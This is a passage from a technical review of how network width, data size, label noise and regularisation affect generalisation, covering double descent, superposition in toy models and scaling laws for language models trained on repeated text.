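$$s_{\text{eff}}\propto\left(\frac{n}{d}\right)^{1/(2\beta)}$$

until it reaches s, at a sample size of the order of s^(2β)d. The lowest possible error is, up to constant factors,

$$\frac{s_{\text{eff}}\,d}{n}+\sum_{i>s_{\text{eff}}}v_i^2 .$$

The first term is the error from estimating the learnable features, each of which has d weights. The second is the signal in the unlearnable ones. With β = 1, quadrupling the data doubles the effective width and halves the error. For a teacher with 100 hidden units and 200 inputs, all the features become learnable only at around two million examples, ignoring constant factors. After that, the error falls in proportion to 1/n.

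How much of the teacher is learnable depends heavily on how evenly it spreads its output weights. When the number of examples grows as d², the theory gives the following growth rates:

| Teacher's output weights | Effective width | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| All of similar size | d | constant |
| Power law with β > 1/2 | d^(1/(2β)) | d^(1/(2β) − 1) |
| Exponential decline | ln d | (ln d)/d |
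| A fixed number above zero | constant | 1/d |

Nguyen and Barbier trained students with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, to see whether this matters for ordinary training. The teacher had 100 hidden units, 200 inputs, β = 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. With 40,000 examples, a student narrower than the teacher had a lower test error than one as wide as the teacher. At several sample sizes, the error first fell roughly as 1/m, because each extra unit could learn one more feature, and then rose beyond a critical width. The researchers attribute the rise to units that fit unlearnable features, which act as noise, like omitted features in linear regression. Students close to the effective width improved with more data at close to the best possible rate.

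This is evidence that a network can be too wide for its data even when it is no wider than the target. The widest student had 100 units, the same as the teacher, so the result doesn't show what happens in much wider networks. That student had 20,100 weights, about half the number of examples in the 40,000-example experiment. By the parameter-counting rule of Belkin and colleagues, the interpolation threshold would be at about 200 units. The error may therefore be rising towards the double-descent peak, and it could fall again in wider networks.

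Regularisation could also change the result. The researchers reset the length of each hidden unit's weight vector after every pass through the data, which kept the weights from growing too large and improved performance. Tuning the regularisation for each width, as in ridge regression, might remove the rise in error.

The theory rests on a non-rigorous method from statistical physics. Simulations of the ideal learner matched the predicted errors, but they started with the learnable features already in place, so they didn't test the effective width independently. Ordinary training also fell slightly short of the ideal, leaving about 5% of the teacher's features, all weak, unlearned even with very large datasets. Nguyen and Barbier couldn't tell whether this was a limit of efficient algorithms in general or a result of their training settings.

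### Limits of search and limits of data

Parity and the power-law teacher give opposite results. In parity, the data determine the rule, but the student has trouble learning it, so more hidden units help. With the power-law teacher, the data don't determine the weaker features, so the extra units can only fit noise. The parity labels are also noiseless and depend on one all-or-nothing rule, so there are no weak features to act as noise.

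Many tasks probably lie between these extremes. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) measured how far gradient descent falls short of what is possible with the same data. In one example, the target is the square of a weighted sum of the inputs, so it has no linear relationship with the informative direction. The best efficient method known begins to find this direction at 0.5 examples per input. A network with one hidden unit needed about 6 when its starting weights were random, and roughly a fifth of that with a good starting point.

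Montanari and Wang explain the delay by the shape of the training loss. Gradient descent first learns any directions that are easy to detect and then reaches a nearly flat region. It can leave this region only if the loss curves downwards along the harder informative direction, which requires enough examples per input. In a wide network, each hidden unit has its own threshold for the number of examples per input, and they take the lowest one as the threshold for the whole network. As in parity, one well-placed unit is enough to start the process. Widening a network may still not help, because the thresholds also depend on the rest of the network. Montanari and Wang proved where the downward curve appears, but they support its link to successful learning with simulations and a heuristic argument. In their analysis, only the hidden weights are trained.

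With plentiful, noiseless data, width may stop mattering. In *Neural Networks and Polynomial Regression. Demystifying the Overparametrization Phenomena*, Emschwiller, Gamarnik and colleagues (2020) prove that any student network that exactly fits enough noiseless labels from a teacher network will also predict new ones well, whatever the width of either network. The proof assumes independent, bounded inputs and limits the total size of the output weights. Then a low-degree polynomial closely approximates both networks, and the number of its coefficients doesn't depend on width. A cubic polynomial in 100 inputs has 176,851 coefficients, whether it approximates a network with ten hidden units or a million. If the two networks agree on enough examples to determine these coefficients, they must nearly agree everywhere.

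The theorem requires very large samples. For one hidden layer of S-shaped units, the number of examples needed is a power of d whose exponent grows as the permitted error shrinks. The theorem also explains double descent only to a limited extent, because the polynomials that approximate the networks have fewer coefficients than there are examples, even though the networks can have far more weights. If the labels are noisy, a network that fits them exactly also fits the noise, and the guarantee no longer applies.

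Width also affects whether a network learns features at all. Moniri and Hassani (2026) point out in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* that hidden units in extremely wide networks often stay close to their starting values. They analysed the first two steps of gradient descent on the hidden weights, in networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs and examples. If the step sizes grow as m^a and m^b, with a and b between 0 and 1/2, the number of directions that stand out in the weights after the second step is b/(1/2 − a), rounded down. This gives two directions when a = 0.3 and b = 0.45, and none when a = 0.1 and b = 0.3.

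In two training steps, the network can learn informative directions that have no linear relationship with the answer, but only if the second step reuses the examples from the first. Widening a network without adjusting the step size may change how much it learns about the features, as well as how many it has room for.

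## Networks narrower than the number of features

Most of the networks discussed so far had at least as many hidden units as the target had informative features. Language models probably have fewer hidden dimensions than features. A model with a few thousand hidden dimensions has to handle more than fifty thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), and the number of concepts those tokens express may be larger still. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

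Most research on superposition uses reconstruction tasks, in which a network has to reproduce every feature of its input. Every feature is then informative, so s is the total number of features. By contrast, when only a few columns in a dataset are relevant to a house's price, the best model for predicting the price uses only those columns.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, introduced the model that most later work uses. The input x is a list of s features. Each is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into m numbers, with m smaller than s, and then tries to recover it:

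$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b).$$

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, and the researchers can weight some features as more important than others.

A simplified version with five features and two dimensions shows when overlap is useful. Suppose each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and the five directions form a regular pentagon. Let each direction have a squared length of 1.447 and each output a bias of −0.447. If only one feature is on, its own output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its two neighbours overlap with it by 0.447, which the bias cancels. The two features on the far side get negative values, which the ReLU turns into zeros. The network therefore reconstructs any single feature exactly.

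Errors occur only when two or more features are on together. If all five are on, their directions add up to zero, and the hidden state is the same as when none is on. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and predict the average value for the other three. If the features are independent, the expected squared errors are:

| Probability that a feature is on | Two features stored, three ignored | Five features in a pentagon |
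|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.0013 |

When features are sparse, meaning rarely active, ignoring a feature adds an average loss proportional to the probability p that it is active, while overlap adds a loss proportional to p², because two features must be active at once to cause an error. Overlap therefore adds little loss when p is small.

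The ReLU is essential to this result. Without it, a single active feature would disturb the outputs of the others, and Elhage and colleagues explain that a linear network never gains by representing more features than its m dimensions. It keeps the m most important ones, much like principal component analysis. Their ReLU networks did the same when features were usually active. When features were sparse, a two-dimensional network represented all five features, arranged in a pentagon. In larger networks with many equally important features, doubling m doubled the number of features stored, and the total number of features had little effect as long as it was much larger than m.

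### Storing examples or storing features

Those networks trained on unlimited data. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same model on a fixed set of n examples. There were 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001, so an example had ten active features on average. They rescaled every example to length 1 and used all n examples in each of 50,000 training steps. Most of their detailed results are for networks with two hidden dimensions.

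With small training sets, the directions of the features looked disordered, but the hidden states of the n training examples formed a regular polygon with n corners. The network had stored the examples themselves. This works because two random examples share an active feature only about 1% of the time, so each example resembles a feature that is never active at the same time as any other. With unlimited numerical precision, the network could store any number of perpendicular examples this way.

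With large training sets, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the rest. Test loss peaked between these two regimes, and the peak remained after averaging over four training sets per size. When Henighan and colleagues varied m as well as n, they found regions where either a wider network or more data increased the test loss.

The labels contained no noise, since the network's target was its own input. Henighan and colleagues attribute the peak to the unavoidable error from compression, which plays the same role as omitted signal in linear regression. The position of the peak is harder to relate to the interpolation threshold. A network with two hidden dimensions has 30,000 parameters and 10,000 outputs, so the parameter-counting rule of Belkin and colleagues would put the threshold at three examples, but the disordered regime began at around 700. Counting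 parameters is misleading here because nearly all the target values are zero, and the ReLU outputs zero for any negative input.

### How robust the peak is

Henighan and colleagues warn that their results depend on weight decay and training length, and that double descent is strongest at low weight decay. Marius Hobbhahn, one of two researchers who published replications alongside the paper, used a tenth as many features, made them less sparse and still found double descent. It also appeared with other loss functions and with a ReLU between the layers.

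Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes at different dataset sizes. The disordered regime began at about 100 examples instead of 700, and the networks began to store features at 20,000 instead of 5,000. His test loss reached 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of exactly 1, since every example has length 1. Neither Jermyn nor the original researchers could explain the differences.

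Jermyn also asked what determines when a network starts to store features. Changing the weight decay didn't move this point, but changing how often features were active did. Networks started to store features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set, which takes 10,000 examples if a feature is active with probability 0.001. The pattern was less clear in networks with more hidden dimensions.

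A later informal report, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), changed the interpretation of these results. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan tried many learning rates and found that the disordered regime came from failed optimisation. Solutions that memorise had the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, or about 500 appearances of each feature. Beyond roughly 1,000 examples, these solutions stored clusters of similar examples instead of individual ones. At about 500,000 examples, the best solution switched abruptly to storing features. Ordinary training therefore switched at ten appearances per feature, well before storing features became the better fit to the training data. The shape of the test-loss curve under better optimisation remains unclear.

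The second descent is also weak evidence that a network has learned features. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,000 features, two hidden dimensions and 22 training-set sizes. Test loss peaked at 500 examples, where training loss was still above zero. At 40,000 examples the test loss had fallen to 0.9932, which is slightly worse than the 0.9924 from always predicting the average training example. A two-dimensional network can't do much better, because five of the 1,000 features account for only about 0.5% of what it has to reconstruct.

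Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the input. This sensitivity peaked at the same training-set size as the test loss, and the two had a correlation of 0.98 across all sizes. In minimum-norm regression, the same amplified noise raises both quantities. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation for the toy network, whose targets are noiseless, but do not claim to have shown that it is the cause.

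### Why loss can fall as 1/m

If a network stores every feature, its loss depends on how much their directions overlap. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this in a version of the toy model with up to 10,240 features. They drew new examples at every training step, so the network had no fixed dataset to memorise and width was the main limit. They used weight decay to control superposition. Ordinary decay led networks to drop rare features, while a negative version, which pushes each feature's vector towards length 1, led them to keep all features.

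When superposition is weak, a network of width m stores only about the m most common features. If the i-th most common feature is active with probability proportional to i^(−α), with α > 1, the loss falls as m^(−(α−1)). The error comes from the features the network doesn't store, as in the latent-feature model of Maloney and colleagues. With α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

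When superposition is strong, the error comes from overlap. A direction of length 1 has m squared components that add up to 1, so its squared overlap with a randomly chosen direction averages 1/m. Careful arrangement hardly improves on this when there are many more features than dimensions. For s directions of length 1, the average squared overlap between pairs is at least

$$\frac{s-m}{m(s-1)},$$

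which is close to 1/m when s is much larger than m. An active feature disturbs the output of another in proportion to their overlap, so the squared error also scales as 1/m. Doubling the width then halves the loss, however many features there are.

In simulations with strong superposition, loss fell with width m as m to the power −1.01, −1.0 and −0.89 for three very different patterns of feature frequency. At the same width, networks with more superposition also had lower loss. Loss stops following roughly 1/m when feature frequencies fall steeply. Only about m²/2 directions can keep their overlaps this small, so the rarest features crowd together. Liu and colleagues found that loss then falls as m to the power of about −2(α − 1), which is faster than 1/m once α is above 1.5. They support these results with geometric arguments and simulations, but did not solve the model exactly.

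### A critical width set by active features

Storing every feature is worthwhile only if the network is wide enough. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained toy networks with 10,000 equally common features and varied both the width and the average number of features active at once. Narrow networks represented some features with directions of substantial length and shrank the directions of the rest almost to zero. Wider networks represented more features, and above a critical width they represented all of them. Even below this width, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions.

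The transition comes from comparing two costs. If active features take values between 0 and 2, ignoring all of them costs about 4k/3 per example at any width. In a network well above the critical width, representing all of them costs about

$$\frac{2k^2}{3m}\ln\frac{s}{k}.$$

This cost grows with k² because each active feature suffers interference from all the others. It falls as 1/m, in agreement with Liu and colleagues. The two costs are comparable when m is proportional to

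$$k\ln\frac{s}{k}.$$

The critical width therefore depends far more on the number of features active at once than on the total number. With 10,000 features, of which 50 are active on average, doubling the total raises the critical width by about 13%, while doubling the number of active features raises it by about 74%. If some features are much more common than others, the critical width is higher but the loss is lower.

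The same expression appeared earlier in the number of training examples needed to find s informative features among p candidates. Both problems involve recovering a few nonzero values from a limited number of measurements, with training examples as the measurements in the first and hidden dimensions in the second. The width required also depends on how the network reads the features back. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that a single linear readout needs a width nearly proportional to k² if it has to work for every combination of k active features. Methods that search for a sparse solution, such as basis pursuit, need only about k ln(s/k).

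Guo and colleagues derived the critical width by approximating interference as normally distributed noise, and their trained networks matched the predictions. Their analysis doesn't cover finite datasets, so it doesn't predict where a double-descent peak would occur. Some evidence from language models agrees with their analysis. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, studied narrow networks trained to imitate a larger one. Below a critical width of the same form, the narrow network's loss levels off at a floor. For Pythia-410M, an open language model, their model of how this floor depends on width used estimates of the larger network's features and explained 99.3% of the floor's variation. Broad concepts survived the compression, and the floor came from losing many finer features.

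### The exponent in language models

Liu and colleagues tested the 1/m law on four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and examined the final layer, which has one direction per token. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. Token frequencies had an α close to 1, within the range where the toy model predicts 1/m. They then fitted the loss as a constant plus a term that falls as a power of the width, with the constant depending on the model family and the test text. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, a little below the predicted 1.

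This agreement makes superposition a plausible explanation for why wider language models have lower loss, but it doesn't establish the cause. Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements cover only the final layer and depend on treating tokens as the basic features. The derivation also assumes that feature directions spread roughly evenly through the hidden space. As a stronger test, they propose checking whether measured interference predicts how loss changes when width or feature statistics change.

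Mechanisms other than superposition also produce an exponent of 1, so the exponent alone is not enough to identify the mechanism. In the two-layer networks of Goldt and colleagues, for example, it comes from averaging over surplus units. Those networks are wider than the target needs, whereas superposition concerns networks that are too narrow.

Depth is a further complication because wider models in these families usually have more layers. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, separate the two effects by modelling the loss as a sum of four terms. One is a constant that no model can avoid, and the others are proportional to 1/m, the inverse of the number of layers, and the inverse cube root of the amount of training. They fixed these exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients. The formula matched the Pythia models, but they call the evidence from these models less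 conclusive for width and depth than for training time, because the models span a limited range of sizes. The fit to Chinchilla, a larger set of models of many shapes, supported the width term better.

### When only some features matter

A reconstruction task penalises the network for every feature it loses. In a prediction task, a feature irrelevant to the answer has zero importance. Storing it would only interfere with other features, so the ideal network leaves it out. The critical width for a prediction task should therefore depend on how many informative features are active at once, although Guo and colleagues tested only the case where all features are equally important.

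Between these extremes, a network divides its dimensions among features according to their importance. Shi and colleagues describe a simplified model in which the most important features each get their own dimension, the least important get none, and those in between share dimensions. Features share dimensions only if their values are sufficiently heavy-tailed, as the values of sparse features usually are.

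Shi and colleagues found no general result showing that superposition improves predictions on new data or reduces the number of examples needed, but there is some evidence that it speeds up training. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), a student network learned from a teacher with 1,024 features of unequal importance. Without superposition, the student learned the features in order of importance and reached only about the first 400. When its inputs passed through a narrow bottleneck that made the features overlap, it learned all 1,024 in parallel, and its loss fell faster until the bottleneck limited further improvement. Shi and colleagues note that researchers haven't shown a comparable speed-up in language models.

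## Width sweeps in deep networks and language models

For photographs or text, s is unknown, so researchers mainly vary the width of the network, the number of training examples and the amount of label noise, and record the test error. A width sweep shows whether larger models do better on a given dataset. The reason is harder to determine, because a wider network may be learning more informative features, averaging over noisy versions of a few, or fitting the noise with smaller weights.

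### Double descent in deep networks

In 2019 Nakkiran and colleagues trained three types of network at many widths. ResNet18s (18-layer image classifiers) and simpler five-layer convolutional networks sorted small colour images into 10 or 100 classes. Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, translated German into English and English into French. The ResNets ranged up to the standard width of 64 channels in the first layer, with later layers two, four and eight times as wide. The researchers assigned random wrong labels to as many as 20% of the training images, trained the ResNets for 4,000 passes through the data and used no weight decay in most experiments.

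With ten classes and correct labels, the ResNets' test error levelled off around the width at which they could just fit the training images. With label noise added, it peaked there instead. With 100 classes, and in translation, test error peaked even without added noise. Beyond the peak, it fell again as the networks got wider.

Counting parameters doesn't locate these peaks. Label noise, more training examples and data augmentation (random crops and mirror images) all moved the peak towards wider networks, although the parameter count at each width stayed the same. The optimiser mattered too. On ten-class images with correct labels, the five-layer networks showed double descent when trained with Adam but not with plain stochastic gradient descent. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit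 almost perfectly:

$$\text{EMC}=\max\{\,n:\ \text{average training error on } n \text{ examples}\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

"Deep Double Descent" uses ε = 0.1 as a rule of thumb. For regression on random features, the EMC equals the number of features. The paper hypothesizes that a change that raises the EMC lowers test error when the EMC is well below or well above n, and may raise it when the two are close. It does not specify how wide this critical region is. The definition also has limited predictive use, because finding out how many examples a network can fit requires training it.

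Longer training also raises the EMC, so a single wide network can pass through the critical region as it trains. With noisy labels, the test error of large networks fell, rose and fell again during training. For medium-sized networks that could barely fit the data, test error followed a U-shaped curve and was lowest if training stopped early.

More data also did not always help. A larger training set lowers the curve but moves its peak towards larger models, and for some sizes the two effects cancel. For a range of widths, training the five-layer networks on four times as many images did not improve them. In translation, some transformers did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000.

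Whether a peak appears can depend on the error measure. Maddox and colleagues followed a similar procedure with ResNet18s on the 100-class images and found double descent in the test loss, which depends on the predicted probabilities, but not in the share of images misclassified. Nakkiran and colleagues had reported a peak in misclassification on the same dataset.

An experiment by Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, suggests that much of the peak comes from relying on a single fitted network. They compared ordinary training with an approximate Bayesian average, which combines the predictions of many plausible settings of the weights. The average showed no pronounced peak. They also trained on completely random labels, so the inputs contained no information about the answer and s was zero. The best possible prediction then gives all ten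 classes equal probability, for a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. The averaged model stayed near that value, while the ordinary one reached roughly four times that loss at its peak, so a network can evidently show a large peak even with no informative features to learn.

### A late rise under label noise

In *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found that when label noise was high relative to the number of examples, test loss rose again at large widths, so a network of intermediate width was best. They call this rise the "final ascent". They found many such exceptions to the hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues, which implies that extra width should only help once a network is comfortably past the threshold.

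They saw it in two-layer ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits, and in 34-layer ResNets and vision transformers trained on the 10-class and 100-class colour images. Noise levels ran from zero to 95% on the digits and to 80% on the ten-class images. The level needed to produce the rise varied a good deal:

- **Sample size.** With 60% label noise, the rise appeared when the networks trained on a twentieth of the data. It was absent with half of the digits or a fifth of the ten-class images.
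- **Type of noise.** With all the ten-class images and 40% noise, uniformly random errors produced no rise. Errors that depended on the true class, as human mistakes often do, produced one at 30%.
- **Weight decay.** On a fifth of the ten-class images with 20% noise, a penalty of 0.0005 gave ordinary double descent, while a penalty of 0.001 gave the late rise.

The effect of weight decay is surprising, since a penalty is supposed to protect against noise. Xue and colleagues explain it with a model in which m random linear units feed a trained output layer, and the inputs vary equally in d directions. The number of examples per input, n/d, is very large, but so is the noise variance, and the ratio κ = σ²d/n stays fixed. With almost no penalty, the variance from label noise is

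$$\frac{\sigma^2\min(m,d)}{n},$$

so it rises until the width reaches the number of inputs and then stays level. A fixed penalty suppresses this variance in narrower networks but loses its effect as the network widens. Adding random units increases the total size of the hidden layer's output, so smaller output weights suffice for the same prediction, and a penalty on those weights restrains the prediction less.

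This suggests that the rise in the model depends on holding the penalty fixed. The test errors below come from the same model, with a total signal of 1 and κ = 0.5, and exclude the noise in new labels. The middle column uses a fixed penalty of Λ = 0.8n/d, and the last column uses the best penalty at each width.

| Hidden units per input (m/d) | Fixed penalty | Best penalty at each width |
|---|---|---|
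| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Limit of very large m | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The best network has about three hidden units per input when the penalty is fixed, but the largest network is best when the penalty grows with width, which agrees with the theorems on tuned ridge regression. Stronger fixed penalties make the late rise more visible because they improve the intermediate networks but barely change the very wide ones.

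A fixed penalty can't fully explain the rise in trained networks, because the rise also appeared on handwritten digits without weight decay once the noise was high enough. Methods designed for noisy labels didn't remove it either. One of them, ELR, produced a late rise on the full ten-class dataset at 40% uniform noise, where ordinary training had shown none. Xue and colleagues regard such methods as a strong form of regularisation.

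They also varied density, the fraction of weights that training is allowed to change, by removing weights at random before training. In their linear model, a density of α has the same effect as multiplying the ridge penalty by 1/α, but in real networks, varying the density reached a lower test loss than varying the weight decay. With enough noise, the lowest losses came from wide networks with very few trainable weights, so the best choice of size can be large when measured in hidden units but small when measured in trainable parameters. Reducing density also helped on a dataset of car photographs with mislabelled images from the web, where an intermediate density was best at 30% and 70% noise.

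### Memorisation in diffusion models

In image generators, the second descent can lead to a poor solution. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, then generates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on 512 to 8,192 small grey photographs of faces. They varied the base width from 2 to 192, which gave models with about 29,000 to 240 million parameters. They made a fixed number of noisy copies of each photograph to keep the training set finite.

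Test loss fell, rose to a peak and fell again, but without regularisation it levelled off above its first minimum. This happens because a network that denoises the training photographs as well as possible has to pull every noisy image towards one of them. Past the peak, training still tends to find well-behaved solutions, but these approach the rule that reproduces the training set rather than the rule that would work on new faces. In the random-feature model that Urfin and colleagues solved, variance falls past the peak as usual, but bias keeps growing.

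In the model, test loss begins to rise when the number of hidden units is on the order of the number of photographs, but it peaks only at around the number of photographs times the number of noisy copies of each. Real training runs can use about 2,000 noisy copies of each image, which moves the peak to very large networks, so practical models are on the rising part of the curve. In the experiments, early stopping removed both the peak and the high plateau, and the largest networks then performed best. In the theory, a tuned ridge penalty had the same effect.

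### Language models trained on repeated text

Developers usually train large language models on each piece of text about once, so the models have little opportunity to fit a fixed training set exactly. But computing power for training is growing faster than the supply of good text, so developers have begun to repeat text. According to *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), early experiments that repeated a small fraction of the training samples produced double descent.

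*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) asked how large a model should be when text is scarce but computing power is unlimited. They limited training to 200 million tokens of web text. A standard rule, named Chinchilla after the model that popularised it, recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, or 10 million parameters for this much text. Their models had 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, up to 140 times the recommended number.

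With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes through the text raised the validation loss, which is the average loss on text held back from training. Increasing the model size eventually raised it too. The model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than the one with 600 million, even after the researchers tuned the learning rate and the number of passes at each size.

They then tuned weight decay as well. The best values were 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the next and 3.2 for the two largest, over 30 times the customary setting. Loss now fell at every increase in size, and a curve fitted to the results was

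$$3.43+\frac{0.05}{P^{1.02}},$$

where P is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 3.8 for the smallest model and 3.5 for the largest. Kim and colleagues connect the result to the theory of tuned ridge regression, which predicts the same steady fall. The exponent resembles the one in the 1/m law for superposition, but P counts parameters and not width, so the two aren't directly comparable. The curve also has three adjustable constants and only four model sizes behind it. The steady fall is better supported than the exact exponent or the limit of 3.43, although repeating the fit with three random seeds changed the limit by at most 0.02.

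Averaging several models used the extra parameters better than training one larger model. When the researchers averaged the predictions of three separately trained models with 300 million parameters each, the loss was below the limit they had estimated for a single infinitely large model. They estimated a loss limit of 3.34 for the average of many such models, and 3.27 after retuning how each model was trained. The retuned models had less weight decay and more passes through the text, so each one overfitted more on its own. Averaging then cancelled part of their errors, as it does for networks with random features. Kim and colleagues suggest that averaging also helps because each network may pick up only some of the features that could predict the next token, and different networks pick up different ones.

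### Scaling laws with and without a cost for overfitting

Two groups have since tried to summarise such results in a formula, and at first sight they disagree about whether a model can be too large. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens and for up to 16 passes. Writing n for the number of unique tokens, P for the number of parameters and R for the number of passes after the first, their formula is

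$$E+\frac{A}{P^{a}}+\frac{B}{(n(1+R))^{b}}+C\,R^{\delta}\left(\frac{P}{n^{\gamma}}\right)^{\kappa},$$

where the other letters are fitted constants, unrelated to their earlier uses. The first three terms treat repeated text as though it were new. The last is the cost of overfitting, which grows with repetition and model size and shrinks as the amount of unique text grows. Its exponents δ and κ are both above 1, so the cost grows faster than in proportion. For any fixed number of repeated passes, this term eventually outweighs the benefit of a larger model.

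The formula still leads to fairly large models, because it also includes a penalty for repeating data. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed computing budget, Lovelace and colleagues used it to choose a model with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes over the data. Its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was 17.7. The Chinchilla formula, which has no penalty for repetition, led to 700 million parameters, ten passes and a perplexity of 20.4.

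The overfitting penalty depends heavily on weight decay. In a simpler version of the formula, with a penalty proportional to RP/n, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 reduced the penalty coefficient by about 70%. A model could then be more than three times as large with the same penalty. Strong weight decay made models slightly worse when they were trained on the text only once, so the best setting depended on how scarce the text was.

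Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, used a formula with no overfitting cost at all:

$$E+\left(\frac{A}{P^{\rho}}+\frac{B}{n^{\rho/(1+a)}}\right)^{a/\rho}.$$

Here the loss always falls as P grows, towards a limit that depends on n. They fitted the formula to five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million tokens. Its typical error was 0.008, compared with 0.027 for the Chinchilla formula. In the experiments, extra text helped large models more than small ones. The Chinchilla formula implies that it helps them equally, because it adds separate terms for model size and data.

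The two formulas describe different procedures. Lovelace and colleagues held weight decay fixed within each fit, so their overfitting term describes how larger models perform at that setting. Xu and colleagues retuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes for every combination of model size and data, which removed most of the harm from overfitting before they fitted their formula. The difference parallels the two columns of the table for noisy labels.

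Preventing extra parameters from doing harm doesn't make them useful. With 100 million tokens, the model with 1.4 billion parameters had a loss of about 3.35, and the fitted formula gives 3.31 for an infinitely large one. Doubling the text would lower that limit to about 3.06. Xu and colleagues motivate their formula by treating language as a long list of skills, some needed much more often than others. In this account, even a model with unlimited capacity can learn only skills that the text demonstrates often enough. The number of learnable skills resembles the effective width of a teacher network. The fitted exponent implies that doubling the text increases this number by about 83%, but the researchers infer this from the loss and never identify the skills.

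A result from October 2026 supports this explanation of the disagreement, with a qualification. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, showed that under the formula of Lovelace and colleagues, with 100 million tokens and fixed weight decay, the lowest achievable loss starts to rise once the computing budget passes a modest level. They searched for the best settings in 110 combinations of model size, data and passes. The best weight decay grew roughly as

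$$n^{-0.87}\,P^{0.40}\,(1+R)^{0.66}.$$

A model ten times as large therefore needs about 2.5 times the weight decay, and ten times as much unique text reduces the weight decay needed to about a seventh.

This rule improved the results considerably, but the loss of single models still rose at the largest budgets. Baron and colleagues suggest that the rule was extrapolated too far beyond the runs used to fit it. Kim and colleagues had tuned each model directly, which may be why they saw no such rise. When Baron and colleagues could also use computing power to average several models, loss fell throughout the range they tested, from 3.27 at 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations to under 3.20 at 10²⁰. Their method soon stopped enlarging the individual models and added more of them instead.

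Other settings may also matter. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that training on smaller batches of text can lower the loss on repeated data when the other settings are retuned for each batch size. A curve of loss against model size therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the models.

### How much double descent matters in practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent rarely appears in real applications and that researchers shouldn't treat it as a puzzle that needs its own solution. They repeat an objection from their earlier work with Curth, that parameter counts measure complexity badly. Their main practical point is that developers normally regularise their models, by methods such as early stopping, and that suitable regularisation removes double descent.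 They add that large studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally don't show it.

The original experiments mostly support them. OpenAI, where some of the work took place, said the finding holds "when not using early stopping or regularization". Nakkiran and colleagues also reported that many of their effects vanished when they stopped training at the best moment, and that they never saw more data worsen performance when they did so. But ResNets on the 100-class images kept their double-descent curve even with the best early stopping, and the five-layer networks kept theirs with weight decay and 20% label noise.

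The evidence from language models is weaker than it looks. The main scaling studies trained on mostly fresh text, so there was no small, fixed set of examples for the models to fit exactly, and the lack of a peak doesn't show that regularisation removed it. Now that developers repeat their text, the usual weight decay has proved far too weak, and larger models did worse as a result. But no recent experiment has shown a full double-descent curve in this setting. Lovelace and colleagues note that their formula doesn't allow for one, and the higher loss of the largest untuned model in Kim and colleagues' study could be ordinary overfitting.

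Jeffares and van der Schaar credit double descent with prompting new measures of complexity and new rules for setting learning rates, and with making researchers reconsider memorisation, benign overfitting and the trade-off between bias and variance. They advise using it as a test case for general theories of learning. The recent language-model work fits that advice well, since its most useful idea, that regularisation should grow with model size, came partly from the theory of ridge regression and applies whether or not a peak appears.

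### Why width sweeps don't reveal the informative dimension

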